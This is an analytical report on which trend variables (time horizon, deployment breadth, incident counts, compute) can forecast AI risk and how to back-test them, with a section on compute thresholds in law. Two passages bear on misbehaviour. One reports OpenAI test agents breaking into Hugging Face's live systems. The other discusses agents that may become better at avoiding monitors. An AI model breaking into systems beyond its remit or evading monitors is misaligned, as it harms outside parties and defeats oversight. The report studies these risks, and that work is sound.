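One likely cause of the time-horizon trend is the growth of computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what would happen if that growth slowed. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency improves at a rate set by the computing power available for experiments. Both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady exponential rates in the years they studied. From these premises they derive

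future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth).

If compute grows half as fast, the horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to 14. In this model, slower compute growth leaves developers with less compute for training and also slows their discovery of better methods.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and slows afterwards. In their projection, the 50 per cent horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80 per cent horizon reaches one month seven years later than under the simple trend.

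The delay is longer at 80 per cent because more of the growth happens after the slowdown. Suppose compute growth halves after two years in the earlier example, which has a seven-month doubling time. The 50 per cent horizon gets from 16 hours to a month just before the slowdown, so it isn't delayed. The 80 per cent horizon has completed only 3.4 of its 6.7 doublings by then, and the rest take 14 months each, so it takes about 70 months in total instead of 47.

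As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each family trained with one set of methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, levelling off somewhat at the high end. They do not consider this result decisive, and it tests only the effect of training compute. The evidence that experimental compute leads to better methods is largely that compute and horizons grew together, as did many other things in those years.

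The paper's most contestable assumption is that research labour, human or artificial, doesn't limit progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods ever faster without needing more chips. People who worry about automated research fear something close to that, and the projected delay is a forecast for a world in which it doesn't happen. Recent horizons have also grown faster than the paper's seven-month trend. The paper's lesson that a slowdown delays distant milestones most is more useful today than the dates it projects.

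### Novices, automated research and agents in wide use

Time horizon is a poor choice for projecting misuse by novices. It measures what a model does alone, not how much it helps a person, and performance on software tasks is weak evidence about laboratory work. It is more relevant to cyberattacks, which part of the suite covers. An attacker may not need a reliable model. If each attempt at a break-in succeeded 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, ten attempts would give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. GPT-5 always fails some tasks, so attempts are not fully independent and the real chance would be lower. A forecaster projecting cyberattacks should still use the 50 per cent horizon or one at a lower success rate, because projections from the 80 per cent horizon would date the risk too late.

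The time horizon is best suited to projecting the risk from automated AI research, because its tasks include machine-learning engineering, it tests finished models with their tools, and the series goes back to 2019. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR once suggested that substantially automating AI research might require a horizon of tens of hours. Models have now reached roughly that level on checkable tasks. A forecaster who treated tens of hours as the danger point would have concluded that models had reached it, even though METR's staff still find the models' evaluation designs useless. The horizon is better evidence of when AI will take over the engineering in AI research than of when it will choose the experiments, and it does not measure how well people oversee the work.

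For agents in wide use, the important failures are much rarer than the ones METR counts. An agent that fails one task in a hundred could still do a lot of damage across millions of users, but METR can't yet measure a 99 per cent horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1 per cent of them faulty. If design mistakes made 2 per cent of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would appear to have a 99 per cent horizon of zero. METR also marks each task only as a pass or a fail, so an agent that gives up harmlessly gets the same mark as one that deletes a customer's files.

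## Deployment breadth

A model's time horizon is the same whether ten people use the model or a billion do. Deployment breadth describes that use, so it is more directly related to the harm from everyday mistakes than any measure of capability is. But the phrase covers at least six quantities that can change independently: the number of users, the tasks each user delegates, the permissions agents have, the dependence of important services on AI, the availability of model weights, and use inside AI companies.

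### Users, tasks and permissions

User numbers are the easiest to find. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, and OpenAI (2025) had reported more than 800 million a year earlier. Alphabet said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million in a year. The two companies' totals aren't comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but isn't a weekly user in most weeks. Adding the totals would also double-count people who use both apps.

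Growth in users has been uneven. OpenAI reached a billion users later than it had expected, as rivals caught up, according to CTV News. It then grew from 1 billion in July to 1.2 billion by the end of September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Like benchmark scores, user numbers have a ceiling. If OpenAI's user base grew 1.5-fold a year, it would exceed the world's population within five years.

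The number of tasks has no such ceiling and can grow much faster. Between October 2025 and the first months of 2026, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 800 million to 900 million, while the text passing through OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies' software uses, rose from 6 billion to more than 15 billion tokens a minute. Tokens are only a rough guide to tasks, since a model that reasons for longer uses more of them on the same task. Some people already delegate a great deal. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. OpenAI's comparable tools, Codex and ChatGPT Work, had more than 35 million weekly users in September, about 3 per cent of OpenAI's total weekly users.

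Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the number of users everywhere grew 1.5-fold, as OpenAI's did, agent capacity per user would have roughly tripled. This is an estimate of potential rather than actual use, since some chips sit idle or train new models.

Permissions can change overnight without affecting any of these numbers. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic was due to stop Claude Code from asking most subscribers for approval before every action, according to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026). A classifier now approves most actions by default. The following month OpenAI introduced Dots, personal agents that connect to a user's other apps and keep working in the background (Scribner, 2026, *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*). Fortune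 reported in December that Dots can make purchases through connected accounts and that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for a competing agent, Muse. To project financial losses, a forecaster would need to know how many of those people let the agent spend money, and up to what limit.

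### Dependence and published weights

The number of business customers is a poor proxy for dependence, meaning how much would stop or go wrong if the AI failed. OpenAI has 2.5 million business customers, but that total counts a café that writes its menus with ChatGPT the same as a hospital that uses it to triage patients. User numbers, which EU law includes among its criteria for stricter rules on a model, have the same problem.

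The decisions companies delegate to AI are more informative. OpenAI's new Decisions API lets a business define a fixed set of outcomes, such as approving or rejecting a request, and have a model choose among them in real time. A day without the service would be a nuisance if the requests are for refunds, but could be serious if they are for emergency loans, especially if the company no longer employs anyone who can take over. No public data series tracks which decisions companies delegate, so an analyst worried about a particular service would have to ask its operators how long they could continue without the model.

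Use is even harder to track when a model's weights are published, because the developer can't see what people do with the copies they download. Download counts don't measure use either, since someone can serve a million people from one download or make a thousand downloads only for automated tests. A forecaster can record when a model of a given ability became available to everyone, but not how widely people then used it. The release date still matters because nobody can recall a model once its weights are published.

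### A formula for routine failures

For failures that happen often, the expected harm over a period is

expected harm = U × T × F × S,

where U is the number of users, T the tasks each one delegates, F the share of tasks that fail, and S the average cost of a failure. In this invented example, a developer halves its agent's failure rate in a year:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
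| Users | 100 million | 150 million | × 1.5 |
| Tasks per user per day | 2 | 8 | × 4 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | × 0.5 |
| Failures per day | 200,000 | 600,000 | × 3 |

The agent's failure rate has halved, but people use it six times as much, so the number of failures has tripled. To keep that number level, the developer would have had to cut the rate to 1 in 6,000. At $5 per failure, the daily cost rises from $1 million to $3 million. If people also start letting the agent buy things, and the average failure then costs $20, the daily cost rises to $12 million.

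Failure rates in real use have also fallen fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended programming tasks staff gave it in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. The failure rate therefore fell from 74 to 24 per cent, about a third of its earlier level. If the number of such sessions tripled over those months, the number of failures stayed about the same. Another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, so the rates depend partly on how it graded them.

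S has to be the average cost of the failures that occur, but it is easy to use the average amount at stake across all tasks by mistake. Suppose an agent drafts 900 emails, of which 10 per cent fail at a cost of $1 each, and makes 100 purchases, of which 1 per cent fail at a cost of $100 each. The failed emails cost $90 and the one failed purchase costs $100, for a total of $190. The overall failure rate is 9.1 per cent and the average amount at stake per task is $10.90. An analyst who used $10.90 for S would get $992, about five times the actual total. Calculating the harm separately for each type of task and adding the results is safer, and it also shows which types of task cause the most harm.

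The formula gives an average, which is the same whether agents make 600,000 unrelated mistakes every day or all 219 million on one day of the year. Banks and customer-service departments could handle the daily mistakes but not 219 million at once. A forecaster who cares about the worst day needs to know how many agents use the same model and how quickly the company can stop them. The formula also doesn't help much with deliberate attacks, where one user out of a billion may account for nearly all the damage.

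### Mythos Preview, a capable model with few users

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, had very few users at first. Judged by deployment breadth alone, it would have ranked among the least important models of the year. Yet in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the programme through which selected organisations secured their software, the model found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic writes that defenders already had more difficulty repairing flaws fast enough than finding them. Attackers with the same access could have found flaws in the same systems.

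When companies restrict models for such reasons, the most dangerous models have the fewest users, and someone who judged risk by number of users might wrongly conclude that popular models are riskier. The low user count reflects a safeguard that the company can remove. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with protections that sent some requests to a weaker model. Access to this level of ability expanded from a small group to anyone with an account in two months, which no trend in user numbers would have predicted.

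### Use inside AI companies

Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview before anyone outside the company had it. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI. Public usage figures exclude this kind of internal use, and including it would barely change them. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, fewer than one for every thousand weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work. But those agents were helping to build the next models, which is how automated AI research would begin.

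In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that companies have stronger models than the public does and run them with more computing power, about 10,000 times as much by his offhand guess. Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. During an OpenAI test of hacking ability, a group of agents that no customer had deployed broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

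Companies' own figures for internal use vary widely with what they count. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It also believes the true gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold median in its poll. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast.

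METR's outside assessment instead measured how fast Anthropic's models improve on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result as roughly twice the earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. A forecast that used the eightfold growth in code as its measure of research speed would fall far outside that range.

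### Anthropic's three measurements

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own values for the three measurements it had proposed. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026) lists the values and explains what an outsider would need to verify them.

| Measurement | Anthropic's value | What a check would require |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI research AI performs | August: AI led 26% of the work, at least collaborated on over 90%, and did none of it fully autonomously | A common method, and an outside test of the model that grades the work |
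| Oversight of agents | August: monitors covered 100% of actions and blocked 0.002%; people reviewed about 50 cases a week | The monitors' detection rate for known misbehaviour, and independent attempts to evade them |
| Allocation of compute | 13 to 20 July: 6% of AI research compute went to safety, and 12% of the compute for AI-led research | Published definitions, and a repeat of the classification on a random sample |

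AI "leads" research when it does most of the work while a person gives high-level instructions and supervises. 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that AI had led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research in February. Rapid growth from such a low base is hard to extrapolate. If the February value was 1 per cent, a straight line through it and the later figure of 26 per cent reaches 90 per cent around the end of 2027, while an S-curve through the same points reaches it by February 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, and perhaps to have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year.

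The share can also rise without AI replacing any human work. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that such a measure doesn't account for how AI changes what a company chooses to do. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened. If a team completes 100 tasks a month by hand and then has AI lead 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done, AI leads 26 per cent of the team's tasks, yet people do as much as before. To see whether AI is taking over research, the company would have to follow a fixed set of tasks over time.

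The 0.002 per cent is the share of decisions that were blocked, about one in 47,000. Anthropic analysed over a billion decisions in August, so more than 21,000 were blocked that month. 杨 warns that this is not the rate at which agents make mistakes or behave dangerously. Leaving false alarms aside, the monitors missed about 2,300 bad actions that month if they catch 90 per cent of them, and about 190,000 if they catch 10 per cent. Without knowing the detection rate, an outsider can't tell whether a falling share of blocked actions means that agents behave better or that they have become better at avoiding the monitors.

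Anthropic took the compute figures from a single week. One large training run, a round of safety tests, or the choice of what to count as safety research could have shifted them. Compute may still be the easiest of the measurements for an outsider to check. The company describes it as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

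All these values come from a company that chose the definitions, supplied the data and also takes part in the debate over pacing. The values could still be right, and some are unflattering to the company, but nobody outside it can yet reproduce them. Companies that measure themselves by different rules will also produce numbers that look comparable but aren't. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them about the same access as its internal risk teams. Even then, an evaluator may see evidence that it cannot publish, as METR did.

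### Counting incidents

Incident counts seem to avoid these problems because they record harm itself. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, gathers reports of harm or near-harm in which an AI system allegedly played a part. Most of the reports are news articles, and editors group those about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds such events in the news automatically. Both are good for learning how AI systems fail. As trend variables they have a serious weakness, because

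reported incidents = actual incidents × share reported,

and the share reported changes. Suppose incidents triple from 10,000 to 30,000 a year while the share that reaches a database falls from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, because journalists have lost interest in familiar mistakes. The database shows 300 incidents in both years. The opposite happens when AI becomes a popular subject, or when a new law makes companies report what they used to keep to themselves. The count then jumps even if nothing has become more dangerous.

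Counting incidents also gives very different events equal weight. A chatbot that embarrasses one company and a fault that affects a million customers may each be a single entry. The break-in at Hugging Face would also count once, although researchers learned more from it about the danger of agents than they would from hundreds of ordinary errors. Companies use looser definitions for their own records. An Axios headline that Scribner links to refers to leading AI companies investigating "tens of thousands of security incidents", far more than journalists could cover one by one.

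Comparing two incident databases can give a rough estimate of how many incidents they miss. Ecologists use the same method to count animals, by marking those in one catch and seeing how many turn up in a second. If one database lists 300 incidents for a year, another lists 200, and 120 appear in both, then the first includes 60 per cent of the second's list. If it includes the same share of all incidents, there were about 500. The true number is probably higher, because both databases depend on the news, so an incident listed in one is more likely to be listed in the other. Repeating the calculation each year could still reveal changes in coverage that can't be seen from either count alone.

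A narrower count avoids more of these distortions. Customers have a reason to dispute a purchase they did not want whether or not a journalist is interested, so banks could record how many disputes involve an AI agent. Dividing that number by the number of purchases agents make would give a failure rate, and the amounts refunded would partly measure severity.

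## Testing a variable before relying on it

Most trend variables have several years of published values, so a forecaster can check how well one would have worked in the past before relying on it. The check has six steps: hiding the recent data and forecasting them, comparing the result with a forecast from the calendar date alone, looking for breaks in the trend, checking which models make up the frontier, comparing the variable with one from another part of the chain, and writing down in advance what would count as failure.

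### Hiding the recent data

In a back-test, the forecaster picks a past date, extends the trend using only what had been published by then, and compares the forecast with what happened. METR's time horizon is a convenient example. In February 2025 the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour according to METR. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes (METR, 2026).

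| Assumed doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | Forecast range, from the uncertainty in the starting value | Measured value divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 1.7 to 5.8 hours | 3.7 |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 4.3 to 14 hours | 1.5 |

The seven-month trend, METR's headline result when it introduced the measure, failed this test. At that pace the horizon would have reached 12 hours in March 2027, so a defence planned around it would have been about 13 months late. The measured value is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but that interval barely overlaps the range of the seven-month forecast.

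It is less clear whether the four-month forecast was too low or too high. Excluding the tasks METR had published, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, slightly below the forecast of 8 hours. The test therefore gives good reason to reject the slower trend but doesn't show how accurate the faster one was.

A fair back-test uses only the estimates available on the chosen date, because hindsight can make the results look better than they should. METR's estimate of a 4.3-month doubling time for models since 2023 comes from a January 2026 fit that includes the models of 2025, so it can't fairly be used to test a forecast of those models. The older values have changed too, since METR's new task suite lowered its estimates for GPT-4. In this case, the choice of slope matters far more than the starting value. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 56 minutes on the old suite gives a forecast of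 3.1 hours instead of 3.3.

### Beating the calendar

Almost everything in AI has been rising, so almost any two quantities will appear to move together. The calendar date is therefore a useful baseline. If a forecast of the leading models' scores based on their training compute is no more accurate than one based only on the date, compute has added nothing to the forecast.

Pimpale and colleagues ran this comparison with 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models into four groups by release date, then used each method to predict every group after the first, fitting it each time to all the earlier groups. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either an Elo rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results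 across benchmarks.

| Route to the benchmark score | Error starting from training compute | Error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The errors are in percentage points and give extra weight to large misses. Release date combined with PC-1 did best. Compute was slightly better on the direct route, but the 0.6-point gap means little because the table covers only the few frontier models and some test periods lasted just two months. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date works well because it reflects improved methods as well as growing compute. Their compute figures covered only pretraining.

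The date did worst at predicting the scores of all the models, including those behind the frontier. Its error was 14.6 points, against 10.2 for compute and 6.8 for PC-1. Developers release small, weak models alongside strong ones, so the date is a poor guide to any particular model's score. It can help estimate when the frontier will reach a given score, but an official deciding which of this month's models to inspect needs information about the models themselves. The date is also useless for predicting the effects of a chip shortage or a legal cap on compute, since time would pass at the same rate with or without them.

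Pimpale and colleagues based their own forecasts on release date and Elo because companies had stopped publishing training compute. They predicted that by January 2026 agents with simple tools would solve 54 per cent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and that agents with the best available tools would solve 87 per cent. On Cybench, a hacking test, they predicted 55 and 66 per cent. The gap on SWE-Bench shows how much a forecast can depend on the software around the model.

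Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 0.73 in January 2026 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems where 1 is the level of human experts. Their best guess for reaching 1 was December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. METR's records allow a rough check. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, always passed one of the five tasks and passed the others between 0 and 50 per cent of the time. Three months later, Opus 4.6 passed those other four between 86 and 100 per cent of the time. Pass rates are a different measure from the forecast scores, but they suggest that progress ran ahead of the best guess. The result still fits the interval, but this is weak support for the forecast because the interval spans almost eight years.

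Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their predictions might err in this direction. They had fitted almost all of them to models that predated reasoning training, and wrote that such training might make progress faster than they expected.

### Finding a break

A break is a lasting change in a trend's slope. To find one, forecasters have to check whether a line that can bend predicts better than a straight one. Comparing how well the two fit past data isn't enough, because the line that can bend always fits at least as well.

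Suppose an index reads 100, 104, 108, 112 and 120 at six-month intervals. A straight line fitted to all five readings predicts about 123 and 128 for the next two. A line that bends after the fourth reading predicts 128 and 136. If the index then reaches 128 and 136, the bend was probably real. If it reaches only 120 and 124, the fifth reading was a fluke and the straight line did better.

Epoch AI made a larger comparison of this kind in April 2026. It fitted eight curve shapes to four measures of capability. The slowest was a straight line and the fastest a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI started with as few as four or five readings, predicted later ones, then added a reading and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. It then checked whether a different curve would win if parts of the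 data were removed. It also repeated the analysis with the data prepared in several ways, because a company that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster.

On three of the four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so although the test is good evidence that progress sped up, it doesn't show whether the new pace will hold steady or keep increasing. Those two possibilities lead to very different forecasts for 2030. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no break, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed one.

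In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates an acceleration in ECI to April 2024, when the best score began rising 90 per cent faster. The size of this acceleration depends on old scores, which are the least certain. GPT-3.5 scores about 119, with an interval from 104 to 122, while Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an interval from 152 to 158. If GPT-3.5's true score is near the bottom of its range, progress before 2024 was faster than it appears and the acceleration was smaller.

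Once forecasters are confident of a break in the trend, only the data after it are useful for estimating the new slope, and there may be very few. Knowing the cause would help them judge how long the new slope will last. Here, developers expanded reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning and let them use more computing power to answer, all within months of each other. Forecasters can't tell from the dates alone which of these causes mattered most.

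### Who and what makes up the frontier

A frontier trend joins the best models from different companies, so its slope can change when the mix of companies does. For example, Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. When the faster-growing company's share rises, total growth accelerates even if each company's growth rate stays constant. If one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

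The most discussed acceleration of 2026 is open to a similar question. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap, that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. EconoTimes adds that, according to METR, slow growth at Anthropic before October 2025 or excessive tuning to the benchmarks could have inflated the 1.9 figure.

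METR had no decisive evidence for attributing about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although Tadepalli's calculation suggests that total research compute explains much of the acceleration. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025.

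Another reading, close to nostalgebraist's, is that each laboratory sped up once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic more than a year later. The sizes of the two speed-ups fit this reading surprisingly well, since growth that is 90 per cent faster is growth at 1.9 times the old rate. The match could be a coincidence, because METR's interval is wide and the two indices differ.

If the pace increased again as models improved, both at Anthropic and at other companies with equally good models, that would be evidence against this reading. Until then, a forecaster should not project continued acceleration from an acceleration that may have happened only once.

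The choice of models matters within a company too. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump caused by Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks adding recent internal models makes that explanation untenable, and doing so raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anyone who adds internal models has to add them throughout the series. If internal models run three months ahead of public ones and appear only at the end of a one-year trend, the trend shows 15 months of progress in 12, which looks like a 25 per cent acceleration.

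Missing models can cause the opposite error by making the frontier look flat for months. METR warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and has listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those it had not measured.

Todd considered the same problem in spring 2026, when Mythos was a single point above the trend. The jump might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after falling behind. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was much larger, and a big enough training run brings progress forward. In that case, the next models should have fallen back towards the old line. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174, above even the faster ECI trend, makes the fluke explanation less likely.

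### Comparing with another part of the chain

A second variable is most useful when it would go wrong for different reasons than the first. For capability scores, the second variable could be revenue, the amount of work people complete with AI, or the price of computing power.

The eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic is one such check on METR's estimate. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion. Kwa's estimate is also not directly comparable with METR's, because it measures researchers' output rather than the pace of the company's progress, which also depends on compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the labour makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, which is within the range of 1.3 to 3 times that would not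 surprise METR, though both estimates rely on data from Anthropic.

Todd favours revenue as a check because it is hard to game. The cost of renting AI chips is another check, since chips become more valuable when the models running on them can do more. Rental prices had been falling by about 30 per cent a year, then rose by 30 per cent in four months. Like revenue, rental prices can rise for other reasons. For example, a popular new product can increase demand for chips without any change in the pace of research.

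Agreement between similar measures is much weaker confirmation. ECI, AECI and METR's time horizon all rely heavily on tasks that a program can mark. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. If gains on checkable tasks stopped carrying over to that kind of work, all three measures could keep rising together and would be misleading.

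The effect of shared errors can be calculated. If n measures each have a typical error s, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n).

Averaging four measures halves the error if their errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging four measures removes only 8 per cent of the error, and averaging a hundred would remove only about 10 per cent.

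Sometimes two measures turn out to be the same data. Todd noted that Mythos seemed to be on trend on ECI but well ahead on AECI, and suggested that the two indices covered different skills. A reader replied that the ECI figure was only an outsider's conversion of Anthropic's AECI scores. Todd also used AECI to estimate that Mythos would have a time horizon of about 40 hours. The estimate is reasonable as a prediction, but citing it as support for AECI would count the same evidence twice. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and treat this agreement as a stronger signal. The agreement is stronger evidence than one method alone, but people who answer surveys and bet in markets have often seen the same benchmark charts.

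When variables disagree, the forecaster should first check that they cover the same models and dates and measure the same kind of growth. If they still disagree, the disagreement is evidence of which part of the chain has changed. For instance, pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 while the capability indices stayed on their old trends, which prompted METR's researchers to ask whether another source of progress had slowed. The forecaster should then identify an observation that would distinguish between the explanations, such as another acceleration at Anthropic. Until that observation is available, the variable closest to the harm should guide the decision, and the others can justify preparations that take few resources.

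Averaging the variables would hide the differences between their projections. Suppose three abilities are relevant to an attack, and separate trends project them for 2027, 2028 and 2031. The average is late 2028. If an attacker needs all three, the attack becomes possible in 2031, unless a human accomplice can supply the missing ability sooner. If any one of them is enough, it becomes possible in 2027, and the average is more than a year too late. A forecaster has to work out how the abilities contribute to the harm before combining the projected dates.

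### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

After a forecast fails, a forecaster can easily think of a reason why the variable was right all along. They can guard against this by writing down a predicted range, a date, the measurement that will test the prediction and what will change if it fails. Under one trigger that Sarma and colleagues propose, anyone planning for slow progress would have to revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automated more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues also point out that few AI forecasts have been resolved, which makes each recorded failure valuable.

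*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure at the AI Futures Project. In August 2026 the group published forecasts from a model of AI progress, and even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November. METR's report then implied a factor of about 1.7. Five days after the report came out, the group reported that its forecast had missed and moved its forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027.

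The group's response also shows how hard it is to repair a model. Lifland and colleagues kept the old model but discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. The median date of the remaining futures was February 2027. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The model had given the remaining futures a very low probability, so they deserve less trust than a forecast from a model that had passed its test. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusions.

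The measurement that refuted the model was uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3, which would have made the model's error much smaller. A good trigger therefore specifies how precise the result has to be, or requires two measurements before anyone acts.

The test should also distinguish a wrong slope from a wrong variable. Someone using time horizon to project automated AI research might start from 12 hours in February 2026 and a doubling time of 4.3 months, which gives about 83 hours in February 2027. If the measured horizon is far from that, the slope needs replacing, as the seven-month doubling time did. Time horizon would be the wrong variable if models reached a horizon of 167 hours, a full month of work, and still couldn't design an evaluation that METR's researchers would use. The forecaster could decide now to stop using the horizon as a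 stand-in for automated research if that happens.

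## Laws and commitments that depend on a trend variable

Forecasters can drop a variable as soon as they find that it has failed, but lawmakers need a vote or a formal procedure to replace one written into a statute. Until they replace it, the rule can depend on a variable that no longer moves with the danger it stands for, a problem called decoupling. How much this matters depends on what the variable triggers, who can change it and how fast.

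Most frontier AI laws set their thresholds by training compute. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a developer's strongest model may already fall below the states' threshold.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which include any model with "high-impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that its model is an exception, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page.

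*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the developer's resulting duties, which are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

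Besides the compute route, a model can enter the class if the Commission designates it after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). These include parameter count, training data, compute, benchmark results, the tools a model can use, and its number of registered users. They cover most of the usual trend variables, but the annex gives a number only for users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. OpenAI has 2.5 million business customers worldwide, so it would reach that number if one in 250 were in the EU.

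A developer that trained the world's strongest model with less than 10²⁵ operations would still have to notify the Commission. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the legal definition centres on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The new model would therefore qualify. But the presumption that applies above the compute threshold would not cover it, so somebody would have to establish what the model can do, and the developer, who has the best evidence, has the least reason to volunteer it.

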